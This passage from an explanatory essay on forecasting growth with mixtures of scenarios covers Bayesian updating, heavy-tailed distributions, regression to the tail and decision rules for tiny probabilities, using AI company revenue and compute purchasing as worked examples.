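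The choice of base rate can change the weights considerably. Companies' sales growth usually fades quickly, which favours the sudden slowdown. The T/(T + t) rule, however, gives a three-year-old trend an even chance of lasting three more years. With a weight of 0.5 on steady tripling and 0.25 on each of the other two scenarios, the mean rises to 16.3. Forecasters should then adjust the weights for what they know about the causes of the growth. If a company is running out of money to buy computing power, for instance, steady tripling deserves less weight than past growth alone would justify.

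### Updating on new figures

Suppose the company reports 3× growth in the first year. Reported growth can be wrong, so assume the logarithm of each year's figure has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.4. About two-thirds of figures are then within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate.

Under the sudden slowdown, true growth would be 1.3×, and a report of 3× would be 2.1 standard deviations too high. The bell curve at that point is about a ninth as high as at its centre, so the slowdown's weight shrinks by a factor of about nine relative to the other two. The fade and steady tripling both imply 3× growth in the first year, so the fade remains twice as likely as steady tripling. The table continues the calculation for a company that reports 3× every year.

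| Evidence so far | Sudden slowdown | Gradual fade | Steady tripling | Mean multiple over the three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% | 9.9 |
| One year at 3× | 7% | 62% | 31% | 14.1 |
| Two years at 3× | 1% | 54% | 45% | 17.0 |
| Three years at 3× | 0.2% | 21% | 79% | 23.2 |

The figures don't help to distinguish the fade from steady tripling until the second year, and when they are this noisy, the fade is still slightly ahead after that year. By the time steady tripling is the clear favourite, the forecast period is over. With more accurate figures, the weights shift much faster. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.2, steady tripling already has a weight of 80% after two years.

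Working this out in advance also shows which figures would be uninformative. First-year growth of 2× is about halfway between 1.3× and 3× on a logarithmic scale, so a report of it would hardly change the weights, even though it sounds like a big slowdown from 3×. The mean would be about 10.

Some figures don't fit any of the regimes. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in a single quarter of 2026, which would have been very unlikely under any of the three paths in the example. A forecaster should therefore keep a few per cent of the probability for regimes that nobody has listed.

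Updating may not narrow the uncertainty much in forecasts of when AI might begin to improve itself explosively. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models progress as ideas that arrive at random, each speeding up the arrival of the next. Even when the model's parameters are known, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays a fixed proportion of that time. The paper therefore suggests tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

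### Why the mean follows the fastest regime

The share of the mean that comes from the fastest regime grows with the length of the forecast. The next table uses only two regimes, each lasting the whole period. Growth is 1.3× a year with 80% probability and 3× a year with 20% probability.

| Years | Median multiple | Mean multiple | Yearly growth that would give the mean | Share of the mean from the 3× regime |
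| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.64× | 37% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 1.93× | 75% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 52 | 2.20× | 94% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 11,800 | 2.55× | 99.9% |

To see why, write the growth rate of each regime as r (the logarithm of its yearly multiple) and its weight as p. The yearly rate that would produce the mean after t years is

R(t) = (1/t) × log(p₁e^(r₁t) + p₂e^(r₂t) + …)

At very short horizons, R is the ordinary average of the rates. At long horizons, the term with the highest rate is much larger than the others, so R is approximately that rate plus log(p)/t, where p is the fastest regime's weight. Because log(p)/t approaches zero as t grows, a small weight only delays the point at which the fastest regime dominates the mean. In the two-regime example, the 3× regime supplies half the mean after 1.7 years if its weight is 20%, after 5.5 years if it is 1%, and after 11 years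 if it is 0.01%.

The same mathematics appears in a dispute among economists about discounting, which converts future money into its value today. Averaging future values leads to the highest possible rate, while averaging present values leads to the lowest. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolve this conflict by weighting each future by how much an extra dollar would be worth to the people in it, and conclude that the discount rate should fall towards the lowest possible rate. An extra dollar is worth less to people in a richer future, so a fast-growth regime's share of the average benefit can be much smaller than its share of the average level.

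Random variation from year to year also pushes the mean above the median, but far more slowly than uncertainty about the growth rate does. Suppose yearly log growth has independent, normally distributed shocks with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean is then 5% above the median after one year and 57% above it after ten, because good and bad years partly cancel. If yearly log growth is instead constant but unknown, with the same standard deviation, the mean is 90 times the median after ten years.

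### Forecasts without a mean

Some distributions have such heavy tails that the mean is infinite. Nassim Taleb points out that a quantity can have an infinite mean even when its growth rate has a thin tail. His example in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) is pandemics, where the growth rate may follow something like an exponential distribution while the number of deaths follows a power law with an infinite mean.

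The same arithmetic applies to revenue. Suppose a company's log growth rate is constant but unknown, and the forecaster assigns it an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25 a year. The mean revenue multiple after t years is 1/(1 − 0.25t), which is about 1.3 after one year, 2 after two and 4 after three. After four years the mean is infinite, although the median is 2.

If log growth itself has a power-law tail, the mean multiple is infinite at every horizon. The chance that log growth exceeds y falls only as a power of y, but the multiple rises as e^y, which eventually grows faster than any power. Fu and colleagues found such tails in the yearly growth of products, companies and countries. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) shows that they can also come from ignorance. If a forecaster starts with a bell curve but is unsure of its spread, and unsure of that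 uncertainty too, the result is approximately a Student distribution, whose tail gets heavier as the doubts grow.

If a tail like Fu and colleagues' had no upper limit, an ordinary company's expected sales next year would be infinite. A company can't sell more than its customers can buy, so its growth must have a limit. The table shows how much the choice of limit matters when the chance of log growth above y is 1/(1 + y)² and the forecaster treats any growth beyond the limit as equal to the limit.

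| Largest possible multiple | Median multiple | Mean multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 126 |

The mean here mostly reflects the limit that the forecaster chose. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result for climate damage in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). In his analysis, limited data leave the tail of possible damage so uncertain that the expected cost of an extra ton of emissions has no upper limit unless the economist imposes one, and the estimate then depends mainly on that limit.

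The limit on AI revenue growth is at least partly known. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $131 billion in October 2026, and a thousand times that would exceed today's world economy. If the two companies could never earn more than a tenth of today's world economy, their combined run rate could grow to at most about 84 times its October 2026 level.

### Regression to the tail

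Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the costs of large projects, proposes an alternative to regression to the mean for heavy-tailed events. In *The law of regression to the tail* (2020), he argues that regression to the mean presupposes that a mean exists, and that for pandemics, earthquakes and wars it may not. In such cases a new extreme will eventually exceed every earlier one. He recommends "cutting the tail" by acting early and at scale. At the pace he uses for Covid-19, 10,000 infections become 80,000 in nine days and 640,000 in eighteen.

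His evidence includes the Olympics. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, found usable figures on cost overruns for 19 Games between 1960 and 2016. All 19 went over budget, by 172% on average and by 720% at Montreal in 1976. They write in their abstract that Olympic costs have infinite mean and variance. But the power laws they fitted to the overruns have exponents between about 1.2 and 1.7, which imply a finite mean and an infinite variance, so regression to the mean still makes sense for the overruns.

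Nineteen cases are also too few to establish the shape of a tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the power law against a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean and variance, and couldn't reject either. With their fitted values, the lognormal gives a 62% chance that a Games costs at least twice its budget, and the simpler power law gives 44%. The actual share was 53%. The chances of a Games costing at least ten times its budget are 0.3% under the lognormal and 6% under the power law, and no Games in the data has done so. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that a lognormal this wide behaves much like a power law, so their practical warning holds either way.

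Critics have made the same objection to the pandemic figures that Flyvbjerg cites. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to 72 epidemics. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral found that a lognormal fitted all 72, while a power law worked only for the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people. Simulated lognormal data looked just like the real data on both of Cirillo and Taleb's main tests. The choice matters because the expected size of an epidemic is infinite under the power law but finite under the lognormal. The records are also patchy, listing only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485.

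Even where Flyvbjerg's law holds, a forecaster can expect the next case to be ordinary. If the Olympics are independent draws from a single distribution, whatever its shape, the next Games has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking the record of the 19 earlier ones. The tail's shape determines how far a new record would exceed the old one. With tail exponents from 1.2 to 1.7, a new record would typically be 1.5 to 1.8 times the old one.

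Similarly, some company will probably beat America Online's record for five-year growth eventually, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI will. A forecaster needs to know how persistent OpenAI's growth is, as well as how heavy the tail of growth rates is for companies in general.

### Which number answers which question?

People who quote different answers from the same mixture may still agree about the future. This table uses the three-regime example before any updating.

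| Question | Suitable number | Answer in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would a typical outcome be? | Median | 9× |
| Will revenue grow at least tenfold? | Probability of passing the threshold | 20% |
| What would many independent bets like this return on average? | Mean | 9.9× |
| What extreme case should a plan survive? | Size and probability of the tail | 27×, with a 20% chance |

The median can be less stable than the mean. If the weight on the sudden slowdown rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and the weight on the fade drops to 0.25, the median falls from 9 to 2.2, while the mean falls only to 8.9. When a forecast has a few widely separated regimes, reporting the regimes and their weights is more informative than reporting any single number.

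Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a decision of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Fortune, February 2026). If Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth continued, its revenue run rate would rise from about $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build, the company had to reserve computing power early. Amodei said that if he bought enough for $1 trillion in revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore bought less than the trend implied and accepted the risk of turning customers away.

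A forecaster could make such a decision by combining a mixture with his simplified figures for the industry. He assumes that $50 billion of computing power supports $150 billion of revenue, so a dollar spent on serving customers brings in three. An extra dollar of capacity therefore pays for itself on average if the chance that customers will need it is above one in three. In the three-regime example, capacity for ninefold growth is worth buying because the chance of needing it is 60%, but capacity beyond that is not, because the chance is only 20%. A year of reported 3× growth raises the 20% to 31%, still just too low. A second year raises it to 45%, but by then it would be too late to build the data centre for the third year.

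The threat of bankruptcy is a reason to demand better odds than one in three. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion, slightly ahead of the tenfold path. Amodei may still have been right to buy less, because he also had to protect the company against outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

For a government, the rare case may matter most. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts expect that if AI progress is rapid, the share of American adults in the labour force will fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and that AI will account for about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. Multiplying those 10 million jobs by the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress gives 1.4 million. That figure is reasonable as one part of an average, but a programme that can support only 1.4 million people would be far too small if progress were rapid.

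### Can a small, uncertain probability decide everything?

The most serious objection to this method is that a forecaster can get almost any mean by adding an extreme regime. For example, a regime of tenfold growth every year has a multiple of 1,000. Adding it to the three-regime example with a 1% chance doubles the mean from 9.9 to 19.8, while a 0.1% chance raises it only to 10.9. Nobody has good evidence to distinguish 1% from 0.1% here, yet the choice changes the mean more than any plausible shift among the other three regimes.

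In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, recommending that people give up any sure gain for a minuscule chance of an enormous one. It may be timid, allowing them to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Otherwise, it must reject transitivity, the principle that if tea beats coffee and coffee beats water, tea must also beat water. A forecaster who always acts on the mean risks being reckless. Always acting on the median risks timidity, because the median wouldn't change if steady tripling led to growth of 27,000× instead of 27×.

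A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, is a compromise between the mean and the median. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies the same choice for someone unsure which moral theory is right, and finds that trimming partly prevents an improbable theory from dominating the decision, while the median prevents it completely. In growth forecasts, however, trimming could remove the compounding outliers that the forecaster wants to include.

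A better reply is to check whether rare events change the decision, rather than the mean. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus suggests finding the best decision while ignoring all events rarer than some cut-off, then repeating this with ever rarer events included. If the decision soon stops changing, the far tail doesn't matter for it. In the data-centre example, adding the 1% regime raises the chance of needing more than ninefold capacity from 20% to about 21%, so the company should buy the same amount even though the mean has doubled. Nordhaus also notes that a terrible risk may be irrelevant to a policy that can't reduce it.

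If the decision keeps changing, the tail matters, and the forecaster should look hard for a limit. Capping the multiple at 84, the figure from the world economy, reduces what the 1% regime adds to the mean from 10 to 0.8. Such a cap is also a judgment, but there is more evidence about the size of a market than about a probability of one in a thousand.

Weitzman replies that leaving out the tail also means choosing a number for it, zero, and that zero is no better grounded. He puts the burden of proof on whoever ignores the tail. Nordhaus thinks this goes too far, because Weitzman's result depends on strong assumptions, including that people would pay almost anything to avoid an infinitesimal chance of ruin.

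*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a weaker rule, which requires choosing one option over another only when the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. The rule allows a player to take a guaranteed 100 instead of playing the St Petersburg game, a lottery with an infinite average prize. It also means that two companies with the same forecast, a mixture of growth regimes, could buy different amounts of computing power because one has smaller financial reserves, and both could be acting rationally.
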